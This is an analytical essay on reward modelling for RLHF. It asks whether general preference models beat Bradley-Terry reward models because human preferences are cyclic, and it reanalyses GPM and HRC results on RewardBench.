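# Do general preference models beat Bradley-Terry reward models because human preferences contain cycles?

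## What Bradley-Terry assumes and how data can break it without a cycle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard pipeline, preceded by training on example answers.

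Most reward models are based on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry (BT) model gives each response one score, and the response with the higher score is more likely to win. One score per response cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In recent years researchers have built preference models and training methods that can represent cycles, and they report better results than with BT. Those gains may not come from cycles alone, because real comparisons can depart from the BT formula in several other ways, and a model that doesn't use the formula can gain from those too.

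### The formula and the loss

Fix a prompt and write p(a,b) for the chance that an annotator chooses response a over response b. The preference score s(a,b) is the log-odds of that chance, ln[p(a,b) / (1 − p(a,b))]. It is zero at a tie and positive when a is the favourite. A score of 1 means that a wins 73% of the time, and a score of 2 means 88%. BT assumes that some reward r exists with

s(a,b) = r(a) − r(b),

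which is the same as p(a,b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Only differences count, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing.

In practice, r is a neural network that takes the prompt and one response and outputs a number. Training lowers the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded choices. This is logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

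One derivation of the formula assumes that an annotator perceives each response's reward plus some noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), BT follows exactly. Gaussian noise gives the closely related Thurstone model of 1927. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) interpret the noise in RLHF as the personal bias of whichever annotator labels the pair. Disagreement between annotators is therefore compatible with BT unless their biases have a structure that independent draws lack, as when the people who overrate one response also overrate another like it.

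Training still converges when the BT assumption is false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the BT loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the true and fitted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Training therefore fits the BT model closest to the true preferences by this measure, however far away that is. They also show that BT is exactly right if, for each prompt, the winning response comes from a "good" generator and the losing one comes independently from a "bad" generator. The reward is then the log of the ratio of the two generators' probabilities. People who build synthetic preference data can generate it this way, and if another model outperforms BT on such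 data, the cause cannot be a fault in the BT formula.

A general preference model is any model of p(a,b) that does not require one score per response. The most flexible version gives each pair its own number, but *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that the number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of items, and that without some transitivity assumption the model has no basis for predicting a pair absent from the data. Workable versions need some shared structure, such as a network that takes both responses as input together, or the General Preference embedding Model (GPM) of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, which gives each response a vector and contains BT as a special case. Because the general model contains BT, a closer fit to the true probabilities shows that BT failed to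 capture something but does not identify what.

### From Bradley-Terry to no assumption at all

Between BT and no assumption lie several classes of model, and the steps between them are the ways of breaking BT without a cycle.

Weak stochastic transitivity (WST), the mildest condition, says that if annotators favour a over b and b over c, meaning that they choose the first more than half the time, then they also favour a over c. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) also requires the preference for a over c to be at least as strong as the other two, so s(a,c) is at least as large as both s(a,b) and s(b,c). A triad is a set of three responses to one prompt, with all three pairs compared. A majority cycle is a triad whose true probabilities favour a over b, b over c and c over a. Such a cycle violates WST, and exact ties aside, it is the only way a triad can violate it. Claiming that preferences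 contain cycles therefore means claiming that WST fails, which is a much stronger claim than that BT fails.

The models between BT and SST keep one score per response but change the link function, the curve that turns a score difference into a probability. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) sets out the whole chain of model classes, each containing the one before it. In a triad where s(1,2) and s(2,3) both equal 1, the classes differ in what they allow for the third pair.

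| Model class | Permitted value of s(1,3) |
|---|---|
| BT | exactly 2 |
| One score, Gaussian link (Thurstone) | exactly 2.1 |
| One score, any non-decreasing link | 1 or more |
| SST | 1 or more |
| WST | above 0 |
| Anything | any value; below 0 makes a majority cycle |

Free-link models and SST agree here, but they differ once there are four responses. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars that do 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres to the litre and whose comfort falls in the same order. Buyers always take the more economical car if the gap is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise they go by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of comparisons, and car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%. If each car has one score, the gap between 1 and 2 must exceed the gap between 3 and 4, so car 1 should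 beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in 87.5% of comparisons and car 2 beats car 4 in all of them, because comfort decides the first comparison and fuel economy decides the second. The order of the cars is clear, yet no single score per car fits these preferences under any link function.

Violations of Bradley-Terry without a cycle may well be the common case. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 experiment in which Ballinger and Wilcox rejected every one-score family they tried, but usually did not reject strong stochastic transitivity (SST).

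### A triad that breaks Bradley-Terry without a cycle

Now suppose s(1,2) = s(2,3) = s(1,3) = 1. Annotators prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each time with 73% agreement. There is no cycle, and SST holds with equality. BT still fails, because it requires s(1,3) = s(1,2) + s(2,3) = 2.

To see how badly it fails, look for the rewards whose differences come closest to the three scores in squared error. When the pairs count equally, the best reward for each response is the sum of its scores against the others, divided by the number of responses:

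- r(1) = (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3
- r(2) = (−1 + 1)/3 = 0
- r(3) = (−1 − 1)/3 = −2/3

These rewards imply scores of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. Subtracting them from the true scores leaves 1/3 in favour of 1 over 2, 1/3 in favour of 2 over 3, and 1/3 in favour of 3 over 1. This remainder is a cycle with equal strength on every edge.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) brought this split into the study of rankings. The remainder is usually called the cyclic component, which can be misleading because data can have a cyclic component without containing a cycle. In this triad, it accounts for one-ninth of the total squared score, yet there is no cycle. For a majority cycle, the remainder would have to outweigh the ranking component on the edge between 1 and 3, but there the remainder is only 1/3 and the ranking component is 4/3.

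A non-zero remainder shows only that BT is false. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that some reward reproduces the scores if and only if they add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here s(1,2) + s(2,3) + s(3,1) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no reward reproduces them. The same problem arises with raw votes. If each vote is coded as +1 or −1, the sum around a triad always has size 1 or 3, as Jiang and colleagues note. The size is 3 when the votes form a cycle and 1 when they form a perfectly consistent ranking, so even a consistent ranking leaves a non-zero remainder.

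Training with the BT loss on this triad gives rewards of about 0.68, 0 and −0.68, so the model predicts win rates of 66%, 66% and 80%, when the true rate is 73% for every pair. The probabilities are wrong, but the model still picks the right winner in each pair. When every pair appears equally often, a BT model with a free reward for each response ranks the responses by their average win rate. Under SST, the better of two responses does at least as well against every rival, so its average is at least as high. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) makes the corresponding observation about ranking by counting wins. With balanced data and plenty of labels, a general preference model can therefore beat BT on pairwise accuracy only if SST fails.

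Data can break BT without a cycle. Xing constructs a case where s(A,B) and s(A,C) are both small and s(B,C) is five times as large. With the small score at 0.4, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority preferences give the order A, B, C. But B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, because B beats C so often, so BT ranks B first. A model that can fit each pair freely gets all three pairs right, while BT gets two.

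### What noise and disagreement can produce

The simplest noise is a random label flip. If a share e of labels are reversed, a preference probability p becomes e + (1 − 2e)p. As long as e is below one half, any probability above 50% stays above 50%, so every pair keeps its favourite and flips cannot create a majority cycle. But flips do break BT. If a triad obeys BT with scores of 1, 1 and 2, reversing 10% of the labels lowers the scores to 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42, and the first two no longer add up to the third. Similarly, if an annotator always follows a strict ranking, reversing 27% of the labels gives every pair a score of about 1, as in the earlier triad.

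Suppose the annotator perceives r(a) − r(b) plus an error that is symmetric about zero. Errors in either direction are equally likely, so the response with the higher reward wins more than half the time, however large the errors are. This holds even if the size of the errors differs from pair to pair. Unequal noise of this kind cannot create a majority cycle, because the majorities still follow the order of the rewards.

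It can violate SST, though, as Xing's example shows. Each score can be written as β(a,b) × [r(a) − r(b)], where β measures how well the annotator can see the difference in that pair. A near-even split may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better but the difference is hard to notice, such as a subtle factual error in the other. BT treats both as a small gap in reward. He and Natenzon (2023) show that if the noise behaves like a distance between the two options, the resulting probabilities satisfy a condition weaker than SST but stronger than WST, and that this condition is the only testable consequence. Correlated errors can have a similar effect. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) lists several standard choice models with correlated errors in which majority preferences still follow a consistent order but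 the probabilities do not reduce to utility differences passed through a link function.

Noise levels can differ greatly between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars lay closer to a target angle, a task with a known right answer. The slope relating choices to the true difference varied sixfold between participants. Judging bars is very different from judging essays, but if text annotators differ by a similar amount, and different annotators label different pairs, then noise levels will also differ between pairs.

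BT still holds when the scale of the noise depends only on the prompt. If s(a,b) = β × [r(a) − r(b)] with the same β for every pair under a prompt, then β × r is a valid BT reward. BT also fits perfectly when annotators consistently favour a surface feature such as length, because the bonus they give long answers becomes part of the reward. The reward then measures length as well as quality, which is a problem for alignment but not evidence against BT.

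The symmetry assumption matters because, without it, noise alone can produce a majority cycle. Suppose three responses each have an average perceived quality of 5, but an annotator's reading of the first is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, of the second 1, 6 or 8, and of the third 3, 5 or 7, all independently. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five cases out of nine. Intransitive dice work the same way. Such a cycle requires noise whose shape differs between responses and is lopsided for at least one of them (here the first two), and the majorities in this example are only 56%, so it seems an unlikely source of large gains. A bias attached to particular pairs could produce any pattern of preferences.

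Disagreement among annotators is a more plausible source of cycles. Suppose a third of them rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds then prefer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. If each annotator's ranking is consistent, two-thirds is the largest majority that all three pairs can share. BT gives the three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison, while a general preference model can recover all three majorities.

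Disagreement between annotators can also break BT without a cycle. If 73% of annotators rank the responses 1, 2, 3 and the other 27% rank them in reverse, the log-odds are about 1 on every pair, the same as in the earlier example of a single annotator with random flips. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list intransitivity and annotator heterogeneity as separate violations of BT, and cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of annotator behind them. Ties can also break BT, since an annotator who cannot separate 1 from 2 or 2 from 3, and tosses a coin for both, may still see that 1 is better than 3.

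### Cycles that appear by chance

When each pair has only one label, the data look much more cyclic than the true preference probabilities. The three labels on a triad have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular. If all three responses tie, these outcomes are equally likely, so 25% of triads come out circular.

A real ranking does not make circles much rarer when each pair is labeled once. Suppose that BT holds and that 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3 with probability 0.6 each. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both pairs, and under BT odds multiply, so 1 beats 3 with odds of 2.25 to 1, or probability 0.69. The chance of a circle is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 in one direction plus 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69 in the other, or about 22% in total. A true majority cycle with 60% on each pair gives 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28%, which is only six percentage points higher.

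The count of circular triads supports some conclusions if the labels are independent. Under SST, a triad comes out circular at most 25% of the time, so a higher rate across a large sample refutes SST, but it does not establish a majority cycle. For example, if 1 always beats 2, 2 always beats 3, and 1 beats 3 slightly more than half the time, WST holds and nearly half of the labelled triads are circular. Repeated labels allow a finer test. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two directions around the loop equals the sum of scores around it, which is zero under BT because the two directions are equally likely, as calculated above.

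The cyclic remainder from the least-squares split needs the same correction for chance. Xing took human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and kept 15,001 decisive votes over 74 pairs of models. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. In votes simulated from a fitted BT model, which has no true cyclic component, that share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% only one time in twenty. The departure from BT is therefore statistically significant (p = 0.008), but sampling noise alone would produce more than half of its apparent size. No single triangle of models stood out, and the result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also compare whole language models and are pooled over prompts and people, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences between responses to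 one prompt.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests language models' own choices and finds departures from SST beyond sampling noise for every combination of model and dataset it examines. It calls these preferences intransitive. Its null hypothesis is that all random utility models obey SST, which is true when the noise is independent and identical for every item, but false when some items are noisier than others. Rejecting this hypothesis rules out a single score with independent, identical noise, but a majority cycle is only one of several remaining possibilities.

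### Three senses of a genuine cycle

People who say that preferences contain real cycles may mean any of three things: that the recorded labels contain circular triads, which often arise by chance; that the majority preferences of a population form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example; or that one person, asked repeatedly, would usually choose a over b, b over c and c over a.

None of these implies the others. In Condorcet's example, the population has a cycle but no member does. If each annotator labelled all three pairs without error, the sample would contain no circular triads either, and the cycle would appear only in the pooled votes. Conversely, one person's cycle can disappear when their votes are pooled with those of people who do not share it.

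Cycles within one person's preferences are possible in principle, and Jiang and colleagues note that someone who judges by several criteria can have them. But the evidence for such cycles is weaker than people often assume. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a direct test of transitivity in moral choices, and all 28 people tested were consistent with noisy choice around a single transitive preference. The sample is small and moral dilemmas differ from chatbot answers, but the claim that individuals have cyclic preferences needs this kind of direct test.

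The population sense of a cycle is the relevant one for comparing BT with general preference models, since both usually train on pooled labels. Detecting such a cycle requires many labels on all three pairs of the same triad, which reward-model data rarely include. Sun and colleagues note that each response is typically compared with only one other, once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons and no triads. By Xing's condition, a BT reward that can take any value for each response could then match every preference probability in the set, because there is no loop around which the scores could fail to add up. A general preference model trained on such data can beat BT only through how its network generalizes across prompts.

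## The General Preference Model on RewardBench

GPM and BT can use the same base language model and learn from the same preference pairs, which makes them easy to compare. Zhang and colleagues report that GPM scores up to 7.4 percentage points higher than BT on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. When another team retrained both models, the gap was about 1.2 points. RewardBench compares only two responses per item, so cycles could contribute to either gap only through what the models learn in training, not through the benchmark itself.

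### How the model compares two responses

Where BT gives each response a single number, GPM gives it a vector with an even number of entries. In the smallest version each response has two entries, a and b, and the preference score of response 1 over response 2 is

s(1,2) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

Zhang and colleagues write this as a product of the two vectors with a 2-by-2 matrix between them, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The matrix is antisymmetric, so exchanging its rows and columns reverses every sign. Swapping the two responses therefore reverses the score's sign, so the order of presentation has no effect, and a response always ties with itself. Longer vectors consist of two-entry blocks whose scores are added, so a GPM of dimension 6 has three blocks.

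BT is the special case in which b equals a constant c for every response. The score is then c(a₁ − a₂), a difference in rewards. A two-dimensional GPM is more flexible than BT only because b can vary between responses.

That freedom has a use that involves no cycles. If b is positive for every response, the formula can be rewritten as

s(1,2) = b₁b₂ × (a₁/b₁ − a₂/b₂).

The ratio a/b ranks the responses, and the product b₁b₂ scales the difference between the two ratios in each pair, as unequal noise would. The response with the larger ratio always wins, so no cycle can occur.

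BT ranks Xing's triad in the wrong order. The triad's scores are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. GPM fits all three exactly with the vectors (0.4, 0.2) for A, (2, 2) for B and (0, 1) for C. The ratios of the first coordinate to the second are 2, 1 and 0, which give the right order, and A's small second coordinate makes its comparisons close.

### Unit length and the scale gate

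In the full GPM, the language model processes the prompt and a response, and a small added layer turns its final internal state into the vector. GPM then rescales the vector to length 1. Another added layer, the scale gate, takes only the prompt as input and outputs a non-negative weight λ for each block. The final score is the weighted sum of the block scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different blocks may capture different aspects of a response, such as correctness or style, and that the gate sets how much each aspect counts for a given prompt.

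With a single block, a vector of length 1 is a point on a circle, so each response is described by one angle θ, and the score becomes λ sin(θ₂ − θ₁). If three responses are spaced an angle α apart on the circle, and λ is chosen so that s(1,2) = s(2,3) = 1, then s(1,3) = 2 cos α.

| Angle between neighbours | s(1,3) | What the preferences look like |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.97 | almost exactly BT |
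| 60° | 1 | a consistent order that BT cannot fit |
| 80° | 0.35 | a consistent order that also violates SST |
| 120° | −1 | a majority cycle |

The 60° row is the earlier triad with 73% agreement on every pair. Widening a single angle moves the model from BT to a cycle, but the order stays consistent at every angle below 90°. If GPM fits some data better than BT, the preferences in that data may therefore be either consistently ordered or cyclic.

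The claim that GPM contains BT needs a small qualification because GPM's embeddings have unit length. A single block only approaches BT as the angles shrink and λ grows. With a second block, GPM can match BT exactly if the rewards stay within a fixed range, because an entry that doesn't affect the score can take up the remaining length.

With enough blocks, GPM can represent any set of preference scores among a finite number of responses. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k entries are enough for 2k responses. GPM also takes little compute to run, since it reads each response once and then only multiplies short vectors. A classifier that reads two responses together needs a separate pass for every pair.

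### Cycles built from mixed criteria

To test whether GPM can learn cycles in practice, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, which contains AI-generated ratings of several responses to each prompt on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses that form a loop when each pair is compared on a different criterion. For example, A might be rated higher than B on honesty, B higher than C on truthfulness, and C higher than A on helpfulness. Leaving out one of the four criteria at a time gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each. The exact rule is a little unclear, because the worked example in the paper's appendix uses honesty for two of the three pairs.

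They trained both models on these datasets, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a small open language model from Google. GPM reached 100% accuracy on all four, while BT scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

BT could not have done much better, because any strict ranking of three responses in a cycle agrees with at most two of the three preferences, or 66.7%. Three of the four BT results are close to that ceiling. Only the 50.0% result fits the claim in Zhang and colleagues' abstract that any BT model "behaves like a random guess" on cyclic preferences.

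The experiment shows that GPM can represent a cycle and BT cannot, which also follows from the formulas, and that ordinary training can find the solution. But it is weak evidence about generalisation. Training ran for 50 passes over a few hundred instances, and the paper describes the result as accuracy on the training dataset with different comparison pairs, so the models had probably seen the prompts and responses before.

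The experiment also doesn't measure how common cycles are, because Zhang and colleagues kept the loops they found without reporting how many triads they searched. The loops depend on leaving the criterion out of the prompt. Each label follows an ordinary rating on one criterion, so a BT model could fit all three labels if the prompt named the criterion for each pair. Constructed data can't establish whether human annotators switch criteria in this way from one pair to the next, though they may well do so.

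The paper also gives two examples that are meant to show cycles under unchanged criteria. In one, the prompt asks for a history of the Mississippi Arts Center. The argument is that response A is more accurate than B, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. These evaluators are hypothetical, and the example's own ratings, summed over the four criteria, rank C first with 17, then A with 14 and B with 13. In the other example, about a school cooking competition, B and C tie on 18 and A has 16. Neither example contains a cycle unless different evaluators or different criteria decide different pairs.

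### The original result and the re-run

RewardBench tests preference models on less artificial data. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the model scores a point if it ranks the chosen response higher. The items fall into four categories: Chat (open-ended conversation), Chat-Hard (trick questions and subtle differences in instructions), Safety (refusing harmful requests) and Reasoning (code and mathematics). The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

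Zhang and colleagues trained BT and GPM on about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a public dataset for training reward models. They used two base models, Gemma-2B-it and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A year later, in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained both models again as baselines for their own Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds a BT reward to a GPM score. They had no obvious stake in which baseline did better.

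| Base model | Source | BT | GPM, dimension 2 | GPM, dimension 4 | Best GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 (dimension 6) |
| Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 | 80.99 (dimension 2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.90 (dimension 8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 | 91.14 (dimension 2) |

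The reported gain of 7.4 points on Gemma compares BT with GPM at the best of four dimensions. Choosing that dimension after seeing the test scores somewhat overstates GPM's advantage. The scores for dimensions 2, 4, 6 and 8 were 80.33, 80.43, 82.29 and 81.00, so they did not rise steadily with dimension. GPM still has a large gain of 5.5 points at dimension 2.

Almost all of that gain is in the two chat categories. BT scored 67.32 on Chat and 63.37 on Chat-Hard, while the two-dimensional GPM scored 77.37 and 73.46. BT scored slightly higher on Safety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chat categories may involve more nuanced or complex preferences, which would fit the idea that a single score is too simple to capture them.

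The re-run makes that reading much harder to defend. On Gemma, the two-dimensional GPM scored about the same as before, but BT rose by 4.9 points, so the gap fell from 5.5 points to 1.2. BT's Chat score went from 67.32 to 81.56. The Chat scores are all multiples of 1/358, which implies 358 items. GPM originally got 36 more of them right than BT, but only six more in the re-run. The standard error of a single score at this level is about seven items.

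The two sets of results agree on Llama. The gap between the two-dimensional GPM and BT was 0.8 points in the original and 0.7 in the re-run. BT did better than the two-dimensional GPM on Safety both times.

Huang and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor with four responses per item. BT and GPM scored within 0.7 points of each other in all four comparisons, and BT scored higher in three.

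### Why the baseline rose

The two set-ups are very similar. Huang and colleagues built on the released GPM code and used the same learning rate, batch size (32), number of passes over the data (two) and limit on input length. They trained on version 0.2 of the 80,000-pair Skywork dataset. Zhang and colleagues say they used a decontaminated version of the Skywork collection (one without overlaps with the test set), but give no version number. Both groups probably used the same data. If they didn't, the difference in data would have to help BT by almost five points and the two-dimensional GPM by less than one.

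The clearest difference is in the loss, where GPM training divides the preference score by a constant, the temperature, before converting it to a probability. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 after tuning on a validation set. They list this setting only for GPM, write the BT loss without a temperature, and report no similar tuning for BT. Huang and colleagues used 0.1 for every model, including BT.

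GPM needs the temperature to predict high win rates. With unit-length vectors and no gate, its score cannot exceed 1, so without a temperature it could not predict a win rate above 73%. Dividing the score by 0.1 raises that limit to over 99.99%. A BT reward has no such limit, and dividing it by 0.1 gives another valid BT reward, so the temperature does not change what BT can represent.

The temperature can still change how well BT trains, however. With a temperature of 0.1, the same small change in the network's weights moves the predicted log-odds ten times as far. The learning rate was only 0.000002, and training lasted about 5,000 steps (two passes over 80,000 pairs in batches of 32), so the original BT model on Gemma may have been undertrained. This is a guess, because neither paper trains BT both with and without the temperature. The Llama results count somewhat against it, since BT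 scored 90.56 without the temperature and 90.46 with it. Perhaps the larger model starts with better features and needs less adjustment.

Chance could also explain part of BT's low original score. Neither team reports repeated runs with different random seeds. Even with nominally the same settings, the two-dimensional GPM on Gemma gained 5.9 points on Chat and lost 3.1 on Chat-Hard between the original and the re-run. But BT's difference of 51 Chat items seems too large for chance alone.

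The re-run BT model still gives each response one score, so if that restriction had caused the original gap of 5.5 points on Gemma, it should have held back the new BT model too. Cycles, unequal noise and any other failure of the BT formula can together explain at most about 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Llama, and part of that may be random variation. The re-run also gives no sign that extra expressiveness helps, since GPM did slightly worse at dimension 4 than at dimension 2 on both base models.

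### What the gate and unit length contribute

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of GPM without the scale gate, without the unit-length constraint, or without either. These are their average RewardBench scores on Gemma.

| Version of GPM | Dimension 2 | Dimension 4 | Dimension 6 | Dimension 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and unit length | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 | 81.00 |
| Gate only | 81.80 | 81.33 | 81.33 | 82.05 |
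| Unit length only | 80.39 | 80.46 | 81.05 | 80.18 |
| Neither | 80.98 | 81.06 | 80.81 | 81.26 |

At dimension 2, adding the gate to the unit-length model barely changes its RewardBench result, from 80.39 to 80.33. This makes sense because, with one block, the gate only multiplies every score under a prompt by the same number. It cannot change which response wins, so it could help only by improving training.

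With several blocks, the gate can change the winner by giving more weight to one block than another. On Gemma, it adds 1.2 points at dimension 6 and 0.8 at dimension 8. On Llama, it adds slightly more than 0.8 at dimension 8. But weighting features differently for different prompts does not require cycles. A BT network also takes the prompt as input, so its reward can give more weight to brevity for one question and to detail for another.

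The effect of unit length is less consistent. Among models with a gate, it raises the score for Llama at all four dimensions but lowers it for Gemma at three of the four, although the paper states that it consistently improves such models.

The two-dimensional version without the gate or unit length is the closest to BT, since its score formula differs only in letting b vary. It still reached 80.98, about six points above the original BT model, so the gate and unit length can't have produced the original gap. The varying b could have, and so could the temperature and tuning, which the original BT model apparently lacked. Once Huang and colleagues gave BT the same temperature, most of the gap disappeared.

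On Llama, the sixteen GPM combinations of dimension, gate and unit length scored between 90.18 and 91.90. Three fell below the original BT score of 90.56. These design choices can change the score by 1.7 points, which is more than the 1.3 points between BT and the best GPM.

### Could cycles still play a part?

Each RewardBench item has only one comparison, so a scalar reward can match any set of answers to the benchmark, just as it can match training pairs that form no loop. It can copy a trained GPM by assigning the chosen response half of the GPM's score for chosen over rejected, and the rejected response minus half. This construction fails only if a prompt appears in several items whose pairs close a loop. The ability to represent a cycle therefore cannot, on its own, give a GPM an advantage on any single RewardBench item.

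Someone who believes that cycles matter could reasonably reply that a reward model learns features of responses and applies them to new prompts, rather than learning each item separately. Preferences between those features may form a cycle even if no single prompt contains one.

Suppose annotators tend to prefer thorough answers to concise ones, concise answers to friendly ones, and friendly answers to thorough ones. Each training prompt compares only two of these styles, so the data contain no triads. But a scalar model that scores responses mainly by style can't score thorough above concise, concise above friendly, and friendly above thorough. BT would therefore learn to give all three about the same score and predict these preferences at about chance. GPM could place the three styles 120° apart on its circle and predict every preference. It would then do better than BT on new prompts,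 including RewardBench items with only two responses.

This could happen, but the conditions are fairly demanding. The BT reward can depend on the prompt, so a scalar model can learn that people want friendliness when they ask for personal advice and thoroughness when they ask about history. The cycle causes trouble only if all three preferences occur on prompts that the model represents similarly. Unequal noise between features could hurt BT in the same way, even if people rank the styles consistently, because some differences are much easier to see than others. A higher GPM score on RewardBench would not distinguish between these two causes. In the re-run, the BT model was also trained on Skywork pairs and still came within about a point of GPM, which limits how large the effect can be on this benchmark.

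To test whether cycles explain the GPM's advantage, one could give a trained GPM three responses to each of many prompts and count how often its scores form a cycle. If they almost never do, the advantage must come from something else. Neither team reports this count for the models it tested on RewardBench.

The training data might also contain cycles directly. The shortest possible cycle would need three Skywork pairs that share a prompt and together compare the same three responses. Neither team reports how many prompts have such pairs, although grouping the 80,000 pairs by prompt would show this. If none do, and there are no cycles among four or more responses, cycles could have affected the RewardBench results only through shared features of the kind described above.

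## Splitting preference into a ranking part and a cyclic part

GPM uses the same vectors to rank responses and to represent cycles, so a gain over BT could come from either. HRC is designed to separate the two by giving each response a scalar reward as well as a vector. In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huang and colleagues say one component captures consistent rankings and the other captures circular preferences like rock-paper-scissors. HRC scores somewhat higher than BT on RewardBench 2, but the component meant for cycles also captures some of the ranking, and no experiment so far shows that cycles produced the gain.

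### The formula and the theorem behind it

In its smallest version, HRC scores response 1 against response 2 as

s(1,2) = [r(1) − r(2)] + λ × (a₁b₂ − b₁a₂).

The first bracket is BT. The rest is a GPM score, where (a, b) is a response's vector of length 1 and λ comes from the scale gate. Huang and colleagues call this version "2+1", and a "4+1" version adds a second GPM block. They clip the reward to a fixed range. They hypothesize that general quality, such as safety and truthfulness, puts responses in a consistent order, while strengths in brevity or style can form cycles.

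The split rests on a theorem about games. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, considered players of games such as Go and StarCraft, with a score for each pair that changes sign when the players swap places. Any such score separates into a transitive part and a cyclic part:

1. Average s(a,b) over all opponents b, and call the result f(a).
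2. The ranking part of the score is f(a) − f(b).
3. The cyclic part is whatever remains, s(a,b) − f(a) + f(b).

The remainder for a response a, averaged over opponents, is f(a) − f(a) plus the average of f. The average of f is zero because every s(a,b) cancels s(b,a). Each response's remainder therefore averages to zero, which is all "cyclic" means in the theorem. Huang and colleagues also prove that no other split has these two properties.

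For a finite set of responses that all count equally, this is the least-squares split used earlier, which *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) calls the Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition. The cyclic part is the remainder after fitting the ranking part, so it can be nonzero even when the preferences contain no cycle, as in the earlier triad. Xing argues that annotators' uneven attention will generally leave such a remainder.

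The split also depends on how much weight each response gets as an opponent. In the triad where every score is 1, equal weights split response 1's score over response 2 into a ranking part of 2/3 and a remainder of 1/3. If response 1 instead makes up three-fifths of the opponents and the other two make up one-fifth each, the ranking part is 0.8 and the remainder is 0.2.

### How cyclic is the second term?

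The GPM term is purely cyclic in the theorem's sense if the response vectors average to zero. A response's average score in that term equals its score against the average vector, so every response then has an average score of zero.

Huang and colleagues argue that unit-length vectors satisfy this condition if they spread evenly in all directions. That is true, but neither unit length nor the training loss makes them spread evenly. When they checked the 2+1 model trained on Gemma, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the GPM term "may indeed capture some transitive signal".

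Ranking's share of the term could be substantial. The average vector has length 0.53, where 0 means the vectors cancel out and 1 means they all point the same way. For two-entry vectors of unit length, ranking accounts for at least 0.53², or 28%, of the term's squared score on the average prompt. If the directions follow a bell-shaped spread around their average, the share is about half.

This ranking would be easy to move into the reward after training by subtracting the average vector from every response's vector and adding to each reward the response's GPM score against the average vector. Every prediction would stay the same, but the second term would average to zero. Ideally the average would cover many responses to the same prompt, since the theorem applies to one prompt at a time. Huang and colleagues do not report making this correction.

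A GPM block fitted to purely cyclic data may not be cyclic. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a cyclic game where an ordinary decomposition into three blocks produced one transitive block. The paper's alternative uses only who beats whom, and combines one transitive block with others that must each contain a cycle. Such a split would come closer to isolating majority cycles than the one in HRC.

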